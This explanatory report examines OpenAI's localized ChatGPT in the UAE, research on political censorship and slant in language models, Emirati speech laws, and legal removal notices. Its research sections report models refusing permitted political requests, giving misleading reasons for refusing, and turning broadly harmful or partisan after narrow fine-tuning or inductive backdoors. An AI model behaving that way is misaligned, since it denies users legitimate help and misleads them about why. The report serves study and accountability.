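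Open-weight models can also have slants. Some of the best known, such as Qwen, come from China, where developers have to follow the state's rules. People with the right skills can retrain these models, and more alternatives may be coming. The Human Rights Foundation reports a $6 billion deal between the American companies Nvidia and Poolside to develop highly capable open-weight models.

Albergotti suggests that opposition groups could distribute models tuned to question authoritarian rulers. Ordinary users would not have to do the technical work, but they would have to trust whoever tuned the model, because they could not easily tell what the training had changed. Government supporters could distribute their own models in the same way. Sharing a dissident chatbot would also be dangerous in a country that imprisons people for social media posts.

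Even if a model on someone's phone is safe from remote censorship, police who search the phone may still see it. A worker in the UAE told Human Rights Watch that officers scroll through people's phones during random checks. Workers elsewhere in the Gulf said the police were looking for images of wartime attacks, and nothing in the account suggests they searched for AI models.

The number of people in the UAE who would go to the trouble of running a model on their own device is unknown. Albergotti gives no usage figures, and there appears to be no published count of people who already do this. Download totals would not provide one, because they include researchers, companies and people who try a model once and delete it.

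Albergotti's own account of the market suggests that few people will turn to open-weight models. Albergotti predicts that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic will get plenty of business from people who want to be more productive and have little interest in politically sensitive questions. These people have no strong reason to install a second, weaker chatbot, and will probably put their occasional political questions to the one they already have open. Open-weight models are therefore most useful to journalists, activists and others who already suspect that they are missing information.

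They are even less help against a slanted government version. A civil servant generally has to use the software the ministry provides. If a public service had its own chatbot, a resident renewing a licence would have to use it too, because a model on the resident's phone cannot issue the licence.

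## Does local tuning change the facts, and does it reach users elsewhere?

OpenAI promises that localizing its consumer products may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. Critics doubt that a developer can change the tone without affecting the substance, and some fear that one country's restrictions will reach users in other countries. There appears to be no published comparison of ChatGPT's answers inside and outside the UAE, so the best evidence comes from studies of other models and countries.

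### Refusal, omission and slant

A chatbot can refuse a political question, answer it but leave out an important fact, or include the facts and weight them in someone's favour. In the earlier example of a government jobs programme that missed its target, the chatbot might decline to discuss the programme, describe it without mentioning the target, or mention the target in half a sentence after three paragraphs of achievements. Refusals are the easiest to count, so researchers have studied them most. Omission and slant are a more serious test of OpenAI's promise because the user may not notice them.

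Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) measured refusals and omissions separately in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures in the UN's six official languages, including Arabic. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 responses were refusals. To find omissions, they had another model check each description for subjects such as war crimes or contributions to human rights, and counted an omission when most models mentioned a subject and one did not. This method misses any fact that nearly every model leaves out, and it can misclassify an innocent gap as censorship.

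Both kinds of censorship, refusal and omission, mostly affected subjects sensitive to the developer's domestic audience. Models tended to do one or the other, rarely both, so a low refusal rate is poor evidence that a model's answers are complete.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and another Chinese model, BaiChuan, 60%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals, and some were false. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

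Most of the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The language of the training text therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Regulation is a plausible cause, since ChatGLM, released before China's 2023 rules on generative AI took effect, refused only 10% of the time. But ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low rate, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish cause.

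DeepSeek's omissions are easier to document because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a 2025 audit of DeepSeek, found 72 topics on which the reasoning contained keywords from the question but the final answer contained none. Those topics were 11.1% of the ones on which DeepSeek gave any reply.

The strongest evidence on slant comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The training changed the substance of answers as well as their tone. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes,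 while the retrained one rejected the idea and cited the "people's democracy".

Language alone can change the balance of an answer. Waight and colleagues report that when human raters compared commercial models' answers to the same questions about China, they judged the Chinese version more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of cases. They also found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This comparison covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Arabic is spoken in too many countries to qualify, but the same thing could happen in Arabic. If so, ChatGPT's answers might already be more favourable to Gulf governments in Arabic than in English, without any localization.

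### Can a developer change only the tone?

Fine-tuning is the method reported for the government version. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether fine-tuning can change only a model's tone. They rewrote the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then fine-tuned five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

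The warmer models were more likely to get facts wrong, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Most of them scored about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. The researchers also tuned two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. Those models stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved, so the researchers attributed the added mistakes to the warmth.

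Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that explanation. They repeated the experiment with almost ten times as many conversations and added a version tuned on the original replies. On TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, the small model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74% to 65% after warm tuning, and by the same amount after tuning with no change of tone. They attribute the drops to a mismatch between casual training conversations and factual test questions. When they used examples closer to the test questions, warm tuning left the TruthfulQA score at 74%, but the same model's score for honesty under pressure fell from 50% to 27%.

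Both teams found that tuning a model on conversational style can make it less accurate, but they disagree about the cause. If the cause is warmth, teaching ChatGPT a more courteous manner could itself make it slower to correct users. If the cause is the mismatch, better examples would prevent much of the damage. Neither team tested Arabic, and formal Emirati courtesy differs from the emotional warmth in these experiments. OpenAI could test for a loss of accuracy by giving the tuned and untuned models the same factual questions in Arabic.

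Training a model on political answers about one subject can shift its answers on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. They trained one version on right-leaning answers and another on left-leaning ones, all factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. The models' answers then shifted right or left on subjects absent from the training, such as criminal justice and the environment, and even on some everyday ones, such as holiday planning. Their scores on a mathematics test stayed within one point of the original model's.

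All of these examples had passed OpenAI's moderation checks for fine-tuning. A ministry could supply equally respectable briefings on economic policy and get a model that also favoured the government's position on migrant workers or foreign affairs, even if nobody had asked for that. The risk is smaller with a system message. When Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the system message instead of fine-tuning on them, the model's answers moved in the same direction but much less.

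Training a model on cultural material can also change its political answers. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a model trained to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish also gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) also reports changes in political answers, though with no clear reason for their direction.

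These side effects are not inevitable. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or otherwise unacceptable answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. The researchers suspect that the model learns from the intent behind the examples as well as their content. If they are right, a chatbot trained openly as a ministry's spokesman might stay more neutral on other subjects than one trained to present the ministry's view as plain fact, though nobody appears to have tested this.

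Developers can also limit the spread or try to predict it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found units inside several models that affected political stance on every topic tested. Freezing those units during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics by only 20% on average. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that ideological shifts weaken as questions get further from the training material. According to *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), a trait's strength on the trained topics often has a regular relationship to its strength elsewhere, so a few tests might show how far a slant will spread.

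OpenAI's statement that localization "cannot" change the facts is therefore a rule the company sets for itself, and fine-tuning does not guarantee that the model will follow it. The rule is easier to keep in consumer ChatGPT if OpenAI adapts the product with system messages and filters rather than fine-tuning. OpenAI would still have to check for errors, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing a model to be warm also caused them, though fewer and less consistently than fine-tuning did.

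### What the Oversight Board found

The second worry is that people outside a restrictive country will get restricted answers too. The main evidence is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the full study behind Suzor's essay. In March 2026, the researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They asked each model for critical material, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. They also asked three yes-or-no opinion questions, such as whether a leader had done a good job, and made two requests for content that justified or satirized violence.

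The requests concerned leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The UAE was not in the sample. The researchers made each request five times and collected 13,524 responses. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address, and the models ran mainly on American servers, so the restrictive countries' laws did not apply to the user.

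On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive countries and 14% about the permissive ones. AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary from an American think tank, gives the rate for China as 45%. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Company | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
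| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, refused more often than most, one at roughly 45% and the other at roughly 65%. Google's two models behaved very differently from each other, so neither the foreign law nor which company made the model can fully explain the refusals.

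The GPT-5.2 result matters most for the UAE, because OpenAI launched its local service there with that model. GPT-5.2 was fairly reluctant to write political attacks on anyone, but hardly more reluctant when the target was a repressive government. This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI, but the researchers made only about 200 such requests to each model for each group of countries, so they could easily have missed a gap of several points.

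The difference between the two groups of countries largely disappeared for other requests. Models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and refused violent requests 94% of the time for permissive countries and 92% for restrictive ones. They refused more often when a critic could use the output, and refused flyers more often than limericks, so they were not simply avoiding any mention of repressive governments.

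When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments and to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries. They mentioned risk in 57% of the responses advising against those protests, compared with 12% for the permissive places. Many of these answers seem to reflect concern for the user's safety rather than sympathy for the restrictive governments, although the user could have been planning to protest somewhere safer, such as Brisbane.

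Models' explanations for refusing were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president on the grounds that it would not target any political figure "regardless of country", but it made all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy as something it could not violate, even though the user was in Australia. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused.

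The Board does not know whether the gap comes from biases in the training data, side effects of safety training, deliberate restrictions or some combination of these. The Board's results may depend on the kind of request. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), which used a different set of politically sensitive prompts, found that the country involved had no effect on the pattern of refusals.

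The study was not designed to detect deliberate localization. It never varied the user's location or language, and it tested the underlying models rather than the apps most people use. If a company removed criticism of Thailand's king only for users in Thailand, this study would have missed it. Its findings show almost the reverse of localization, which is supposed to confine a restriction to the country that demands it. A user in Australia met restrictions that resembled other countries' laws, possibly without any company having decided to impose them.

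### How a restriction could travel

Whether a restriction reaches users in other countries depends partly on where the developer puts it. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish restrictions in the software around a model from those in its weights. A system message or filter affects only the service that uses it, while a restriction in the weights applies wherever anyone runs a copy of the model.

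Liu and colleagues tested ten models with political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese models, even open-weight ones, refused requests about China more often than requests about a foreign or fictional place. The models were also cautious with requests to organize people, including peacefully and in support of the government. Researchers have found a similar pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, which often tolerates criticism but suppresses attempts to mobilize people.

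By this reasoning, a filter that OpenAI applied only to consumer ChatGPT in the UAE would not affect someone in France. The government version would not affect them either, because fine-tuning produces a separate set of weights and leaves the global model unchanged. The slant would reach users in other countries only if OpenAI or G42 offered the tuned model there, or if OpenAI used the tuned model's answers to train later models. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

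Governments can also influence models through training data, which is slower but doesn't require a developer's cooperation. Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in a large public collection of training text, or 1.64%, to news the state had scripted or curated. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so other sites had evidently copied much of the material. In the Llama experiment, training on Chinese state media also affected answers in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

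Emirati state media could influence models in the same way, and this would also affect people in Cairo and Amman who ask questions in Arabic. The UAE publishes far less text than China, so its influence is probably smaller. Still, articles that any developer can collect are more likely to affect users abroad than a fine-tuned model that only the Emirati government uses.

### A test that outsiders could run

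Journalists or researchers could test consumer ChatGPT by asking the same questions inside and outside the UAE, in Arabic and English. They would need fresh accounts with the same subscription and memory turned off. They should record which model produced each answer, and ask in both places at about the same time because OpenAI updates its models often. Native speakers should check that the Arabic and English questions mean the same thing. Web search should be off for the main test, because search results can also vary by country.

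The questions should include political ones about the UAE, similar ones about another country, and harmless ones about subjects such as cooking. Before starting, the testers should list the key facts that a good answer to each question would contain. People who do not know where an answer came from can then record whether it is a refusal, how many of the facts it includes and which side it favours. The pattern would suggest a cause:

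| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Arabic and English answers differ by the same amount in both places | Training data, or weaker Arabic |
| Answers differ between the places in both languages | Adaptation to the UAE |
| Only Arabic answers inside the UAE differ | Adaptation aimed at Arabic speakers there |
| Answers about the UAE are more restricted than those about other countries, wherever the user is | General caution, training data or a restriction applied worldwide |

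The tests have to be run from inside the UAE. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a computer in London appear to be in Dubai, but OpenAI might also consider the account's phone number or billing address. Volunteers in the UAE could run the tests, but their safety would be a more serious problem, since the country imprisons people for what they write online. Testers should leave out questions that could endanger a volunteer, even though this would exclude some of the subjects most likely to be restricted.

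Each question also needs repeating, because a model can refuse once and answer the next time. A handful of screenshots proves little. Suppose that ChatGPT refuses 10% of political questions inside the UAE and 5% outside. The number of independent questions needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the results vary by chance, and the last bracket is the gap between the two rates. Detecting a gap as large as the Oversight Board's, 34% against 14%, would take only about 70 questions per group.

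Detecting the smaller gap with two places and two languages would require about 1,720 conversations, or 430 in each of the four groups. Asking 86 questions five times each would also produce 430 answers per group, but the answers would not be independent, because a question refused once is likely to be refused again. If the correlation between repeated answers were 0.5, the testers would need about 258 questions, each asked five times.

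Testers can use fewer questions if they ask the same ones in both places and compare the answers question by question, rather than using two separate samples. Suppose ChatGPT refused 6% of the questions only inside the UAE, 1% only outside and 4% in both places. The overall refusal rates would still be 10% inside and 5% outside, but about 220 questions would be enough.

Researchers could use the same method to compare the government version with consumer ChatGPT. If only officials have access to the government version, OpenAI or the government would have to run the test itself or give outside researchers access.

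## Do notices tell users what was withheld?

Outside testers may need hundreds of questions to show that ChatGPT answers differently in two countries. Legal notices should spare testers and ordinary users that work, because OpenAI would mark each answer it had changed to comply with the law. The value of a notice depends on what information it gives, how often it is accurate and whether anyone outside OpenAI can check it.

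### What OpenAI has promised

In its February post, OpenAI promised that each affected answer in consumer ChatGPT would carry a notice "specifying the type of information removed and the rationale for its removal", without revealing the removed content. It also promised to identify anything added.

A notice could meet these terms and still give the user very little information. For example, it might read, "Some information about a public official has been left out because of local law." This gives a type and a reason, but not the name of the law, how to object, or whether an official demanded the removal or OpenAI decided on it alone. OpenAI has not promised to include any of those details. Describing the type more specifically also risks repeating what was withheld, as in "an allegation that the minister took bribes."

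The message that Albergotti imagined tells the user that the request violates the law, whereas OpenAI's promise is about content missing from the answer. A person who reads Albergotti's message may think they have committed an offence by asking.

Neither OpenAI's post nor the Semafor report includes a sample notice or describes one that a user has received. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, explains how the company enforces its rules and the law but does not mention notices tied to a country's law. It says only that OpenAI "may" notify users when it acts against their content or activity. OpenAI's publications therefore don't show whether ChatGPT has ever displayed a legal notice, in the UAE or elsewhere.

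According to the same page, OpenAI blocks some web results from appearing in ChatGPT's search. If a legal restriction removed a critical article at that stage, the model would write its answer without access to the article. OpenAI has not explained whether this would count as omitted content that requires a notice.

### The Emirati laws that could trigger a notice

The UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* is a criminal law that covers offences from hacking to insults. It defines illegal content to include anything whose publication would harm the state's interests, harm its friendly relations with other countries, or "decrease the public's confidence" in how any government body does its job.

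The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (55) of 2023 Concerning Media Regulation* requires media content to respect the system of government and the state's domestic and foreign policies. It also prohibits rumours and anything that offends society's prevailing values. Fines can reach AED 1 million (about $272,000), or twice that for a repeated violation.

The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (42) of 2025* (2025) divides breaches of these standards into 20 types, each with four levels of fine. Clyde & Co's *A comprehensive regulatory framework for media content violations* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls this the first detailed scale of penalties for such breaches. Under the 2021 law, anyone who runs a website or account and posts content that violates the standards can also be imprisoned for up to a year.

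| Offence | Penalty | What a model would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing material meant to mock the state, its institutions or its public figures, or to damage their reputation | Up to five years in prison and a fine of up to AED 500,000 | The writer's intention |
| Spreading false news, or reports that contradict official announcements | At least one year in prison and AED 100,000; both minimums double in a crisis | What officials have announced so far |
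| Offending a foreign country | At least six months in prison, a fine of AED 100,000 to 500,000, or both | Where criticism of a foreign country becomes offensive |
| Calling for a demonstration without a permit | Prison, a fine of AED 200,000 to 1 million, or both | Whether the organizers have a permit |
| Condoning or promoting "sins" | Prison, a fine of AED 250,000 to 1 million, or both | What counts as a sin, and as condoning it |
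| Disrespecting the state's domestic or foreign policies | A fine of AED 50,000 to 500,000 | Where criticism becomes disrespect |

Neither law mentions generative AI, so it is unclear whether they apply to ChatGPT. An answer to one person resembles private correspondence, which the media law excludes, but that law's definition of media outlets includes "future technology". Most of the relevant offences in the 2021 law involve publishing or spreading something, but one covers giving unauthorized information that harms the state's reputation to any "person", so a single reader could be enough. Another punishes anyone who creates or modifies an "e-robot" to spread false news. The definition of an e-robot is broad enough to include a chatbot, but the offence requires intent, which OpenAI would presumably lack. Being based in California would not necessarily protect the company, because the law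 also covers acts abroad that affect the UAE's interests.

Officials have been clearer about AI-generated pictures. In September 2025, the UAE Media Council said that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval violates the content standards, according to the state news agency's text in Aletihad. It also listed using AI to spread misinformation or attack "societal values and principles" as a media offence. Ata's *Using AI to create images of public figures?* reports that the National Media Authority repeated the rule on images a year later. A model could apply this rule fairly easily by declining to draw the country's president, although it would still have to decide who else is a public figure. Since ChatGPT also makes images, image requests are among the likelier places for a legal notice to appear.

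A federal decree-law reported in December 2026 requires UAE federal bodies to tell people when AI played a substantive part in a decision with legal consequences for them, according to Al Amir, in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. The article mentions no duty to tell people what an AI system left out. Such a duty may soon matter to the public, because the government plans to offer all its customers an AI assistant called Mira from March 2027. The article does not connect Mira with OpenAI.

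### Turning a vague offence into a rule

To comply, OpenAI would have to turn such offences into instructions that a model or filter can apply within seconds. But much of what makes content illegal lies outside the text. A joke and an insult to a minister can use the same words with different intentions. The Cabinet's resolution also bases fines partly on the content's political and social impact, which nobody can measure before anyone has read it.

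A filter that removed only false statements would miss some of the content that UAE officials object to. During the Iranian attacks of early 2026, the authorities acted against 35 people accused of sharing misleading videos that harmed "national defence measures", according to The National's *UAE arrests 35 people for publishing misleading videos amid Iran attacks* (2026). Khaleej Times' *UAE arrests over misleading posts* reports that one group had allegedly shared authentic footage of missile interceptions, which officials said could cause panic and expose the country's defences.

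The ban on contradicting official announcements is even harder to program. Suppose a resident asks where debris from a missile fell, and ChatGPT finds a reliable news report. Its answer might be lawful at first but become unlawful an hour later, when a ministry names a different place. Amnesty International's *Gulf states arrest over 1000 for online war posts* reports that Gulf governments also warned people against content that drew on "unknown sources", which could describe much of what a chatbot learned in training.

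OpenAI would have a lot of discretion over what to block. Four people in Dubai might ask ChatGPT for four different things: an explanation of the law on demonstrations, a summary of foreign criticism of a mass trial, a limerick mocking a minister, and a draft post calling people to a march. A narrow rule might block only the limerick and the post, which are ready to publish and closest to the offences written in the law. A broad rule meant to protect public confidence in the authorities would also block the summary, and perhaps part of the explanation. Both are plausible readings of the law, and users would see much the same notice under either.

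The penalties favour the broad rule, because a website that ignores an order to remove illegal content faces a fine of AED 300,000 to 1 million, while the law contains no penalty for removing too much. The rules would also need regular updates as the law changes. Mondaq's *Combating rumors and cybercrimes*, for example, describes an April 2024 amendment to the article on promoting terrorist groups.

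OpenAI could limit its discretion by acting mainly on official orders. Under the 2021 law, the authorities can order people to correct or remove content, and order services such as search engines and social networks to disable access to it. The recipient has three working days to object. If the authorities reject the objection, or don't reply within a week, the recipient has another week to appeal to a court, which hears the case in private. OpenAI could then cite a specific order in its notice to the user. However, the procedure suits pages and posts that already exist, and an order to OpenAI would have to describe answers that ChatGPT has not yet written.

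An order could also conflict with OpenAI's public promise to notify users. The authorities may decide the "form or manner" in which a service disables access, and the law specifically rules out a contract or code of conduct as an excuse for disobeying. The law doesn't make orders secret, but if the authorities told OpenAI to remove something without a notice, its promise would be no defence.

The state cannot easily remove a passage from ChatGPT without OpenAI's help. Emirati telecoms companies must block web content when the regulator asks, according to the UAE government's *Media regulation*, but encryption prevents them from reading or editing individual ChatGPT answers, so they could only block the whole service. This gives OpenAI some room to insist on notices as a condition of removing anything.

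### What made earlier notices checkable

Search engines and social networks have marked legal removals for about two decades. Google ran a censored search engine for China from 2006 to 2010 and told users on the results page when some results were missing because of local law. It did not identify the missing results, but anyone with access to Google's uncensored site could run the same search there and compare. ITPro's *Google reveals UK's censorship and snooping demands* quotes Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, on the company's general policy: "If we remove content in search results, we display a message to users."

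In 2008, Nart Villeneuve of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, compared the search engines that Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and the Chinese company Baidu offered in China. The four search engines removed largely different websites, which suggested that each company was making its own choices rather than following one government list. The comparison showed that companies had considerable freedom in applying the law, even though Google's notice gave the law as the reason for removals.

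Twitter, now called X, introduced country-by-country removal in 2012. Users in the affected country saw a grey box labelling the post as withheld there, while people elsewhere could still read it. These labels on individual posts allowed outsiders to correct the company's own totals. *Known Unknowns* (2015), a study of more than 20 million Turkish tweets by Rima Tanash and colleagues, found over a quarter of a million withheld tweets, roughly a hundred times as many as Twitter had reported. Most of the withheld material was political.

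Since 2016, a web server has been able to return the code 451, "Unavailable For Legal Reasons", instead of the 404 used for a missing page. The standard for this code recommends explaining who made the legal demand and under what law, but servers don't have to use the code. Lumen, a database that began in 2002 as Chilling Effects, publishes takedown demands that companies share with it. When Google has removed search results, its notice has often linked to the demand on Lumen, so that readers could see who wanted a page removed and why.

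| Practice | What the user learns | What an outsider can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Google's notice in China | Some results are missing because of local law | The same search on the uncensored site |
| Twitter's withheld posts | This post is withheld in this country | The same post seen from another country |
| HTTP 451 | This page is unavailable for legal reasons, ideally with the law and the source of the demand | The same address opened from another country |
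| Lumen | The text of the demand, if the company shares it | The page or post named in the demand |
| ChatGPT's planned notice | The type of information omitted and the reason | Another generated answer, which could have differed anyway |

### Why ChatGPT is harder to check

A removed web page or tweet existed before its removal and usually remains visible somewhere else, but a ChatGPT answer has no original to compare it with. If an answer in Dubai omits a court case that an answer in London includes, the cause may be the law or ordinary variation in the model's output.

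The reliability of a notice also depends on how OpenAI enforces the restriction. If a filter deletes a passage from a finished answer, OpenAI could count every deletion and the notice it triggered. But if OpenAI uses a system message to instruct the model not to mention a subject, the model never writes the forbidden passage. It has to work out what it would otherwise have included and then add a notice. It might omit the notice, or attribute an ordinary gap to the law. The Oversight Board found that models' explanations for refusing were unreliable, so a notice written by the model deserves less trust than one triggered by a filter.

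OpenAI could partly make up for this by publishing the restrictions. A public list for the UAE could give the wording of each instruction to the model, the law it relies on, the date it took effect and the number of notices it had produced. Researchers could then test whether the model withheld more than the list allowed. They still couldn't recover a particular missing passage, but when no fixed original exists, checking the rule is a reasonable substitute.

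### How many notices would be mistaken?

Even an accurate filter could produce mostly mistaken notices, because few people ask about banned subjects. Suppose that people in one country send ChatGPT 10 million messages, that 10,000 of them (0.1%) concern banned subjects, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

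Correct flags: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

Wrong flags: 9,990,000 × 0.005 = 49,950

Mistaken share of all notices: 49,950 ÷ (9,500 + 49,950) = 84%

The filter wrongly flags only 0.5% of lawful messages, yet five out of six notices are wrong. Lawful messages outnumber banned ones by 999 to one, so even this small error rate produces more flags than all the banned content does. To make even half of the notices correct, OpenAI would have to reduce wrong flags to about one in every 1,050 lawful messages.

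Fear of fines could make this worse by leading OpenAI to set the filter more cautiously. Suppose it then caught 99% of the banned messages but wrongly flagged 2% of the others. It would catch 400 more banned messages and flag 149,850 more lawful ones, or about 375 more mistakes for each extra banned message caught. The share of flags that were mistaken would rise to 95%.

A broader law would instead lower the share of wrong notices. If 1% of messages concerned banned content, the original filter would be wrong in only 34% of its notices, because the law would ban many more subjects. A low error rate is therefore a poor measure of how free people are to get answers.

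OpenAI could greatly reduce the number of mistaken notices by sending each flagged message to a slower, more capable model for a second check. If that model rejected 98% of the wrong flags and kept 95% of the right ones, 999 wrong notices and 9,025 correct ones would remain, so about 10% of notices would be mistaken. The two models would miss 975 of the 10,000 banned messages, compared with 500 for the filter alone. This calculation assumes that the second model doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the filter, which may be optimistic when the law is unclear.

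A mistaken notice does more harm than an ordinary refusal, because it also misinforms the user about the law. A student who asks about the history of a border dispute might conclude that the whole subject is illegal. If most notices are wrong, users may also learn to ignore them. But the student can see the mistake and report it, which they couldn't do if ChatGPT had removed the passage silently. OpenAI's appeals process lets people contest enforcement action by email. A button on the notice would make errors easier to report and give OpenAI a record of where its filter fails.

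### Does OpenAI publish governments' requests?

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reported how many requests governments had made for information about users. It also had sections on child safety, European rules and Brazilian elections, but it gave no worldwide count of government requests to restrict what ChatGPT says.

The European Union is a partial exception because its Digital Services Act requires companies to report official orders, including orders to act against illegal content. OpenAI received none from member states in 2025, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. OpenAI can evidently report such orders when a law requires it, but the figure does not cover the UAE.

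Older internet companies publish more about government removal requests than OpenAI does. Google's *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021* shows that the company had reported such requests for over a decade, and that this half-year brought the highest numbers up to then. Automattic publishes figures for WordPress.com every six months and says it cannot process vague or overly broad requests, according to its *Government Takedown Demands*. That standard would exclude a demand to remove anything that lowers confidence in the authorities. OpenAI's main rivals may be no more open than it is. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*, for example, covers requests for user data, like OpenAI's.

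Counting government requests would still miss restrictions that OpenAI adopts on its own. If the company filtered answers to comply with Emirati law without waiting for an order, it could truthfully report zero requests while ChatGPT changed thousands of answers. A useful report would also count the notices shown to users, by country and type of content.

### The risks of asking

A notice may also discourage users from asking again. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found a sudden fall in views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the public learned in 2013 about mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies. The readers had published nothing, and reading the articles was legal. People in the UAE have more reason for caution, and a notice that mentions a criminal law would remind them of the risk.

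OpenAI could reduce this effect by wording the notice as a limit on ChatGPT ("Emirati law restricts part of this answer") rather than as an accusation ("your request violates the law"). It could also link to an explanation of what it records when a notice appears and who can see those records.

OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that governments made 75 requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025, and that OpenAI disclosed data in 62 cases. Such requests rose to 146 in the first half of 2026. These are tiny numbers for a service with more than a billion users, and the totals don't show how many requests, if any, came from the UAE. Under its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025), OpenAI discloses data only in emergencies or in response to valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms. It could cite those norms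 to refuse a request to identify someone who had only asked about a banned subject.

The safest approach would be to keep no list of flagged users. In the example above, such a list would contain 59,450 messages, 49,950 of them unrelated to banned content. A government that obtained it would investigate mostly innocent people. OpenAI could publish monthly totals without storing which accounts had triggered the filter.

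That would not protect someone whose phone is searched, because the notice would remain in the chat history beside the question. Looking for the missing information can also be risky. Under the 2021 law, people who disguise their internet address to commit a crime or prevent its detection face a fine of AED 500,000 to 2 million, a prison sentence or both. Using a VPN to read a foreign newspaper may not meet that definition, but a cautious reader who has just been told that the law restricts the subject might decide not to take the risk.

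## Are other countries getting the same arrangement?

The arrangement reported for the UAE combines a version of ChatGPT tuned for the government with a consumer ChatGPT that OpenAI adapts to local law. None of the national deals compared below clearly includes both, even as plans. Many governments have signed agreements with OpenAI, but most have obtained subscriptions, data storage or computing power, which do not change the model's answers.

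These deals can be told apart from a national version of ChatGPT by checking whether the ordinary product would answer the same question noticeably differently. Storing a ministry's files in Frankfurt doesn't change the answer. An app that declines to write a student's essay does respond differently, since ordinary ChatGPT readily writes one.

The consumer part could spread without any deal. OpenAI's rule about obeying local law names no country, so a new statute or court order anywhere could lead to the restrictions and notices that Albergotti described for the UAE. Versions made for a particular state are easier to compare:

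| Country | Users | What changes | Where it runs | Partner | Political content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, government version | The government | Dialect; possibly content restrictions and a political line | Not disclosed | G42 | Possibly, according to one unnamed person | Not known to be running |
| Estonia | Upper secondary students | Teaching style, language, safety advice | Data stays in Europe | A foundation with state and company funding | No reported change | Running since January 2026 |
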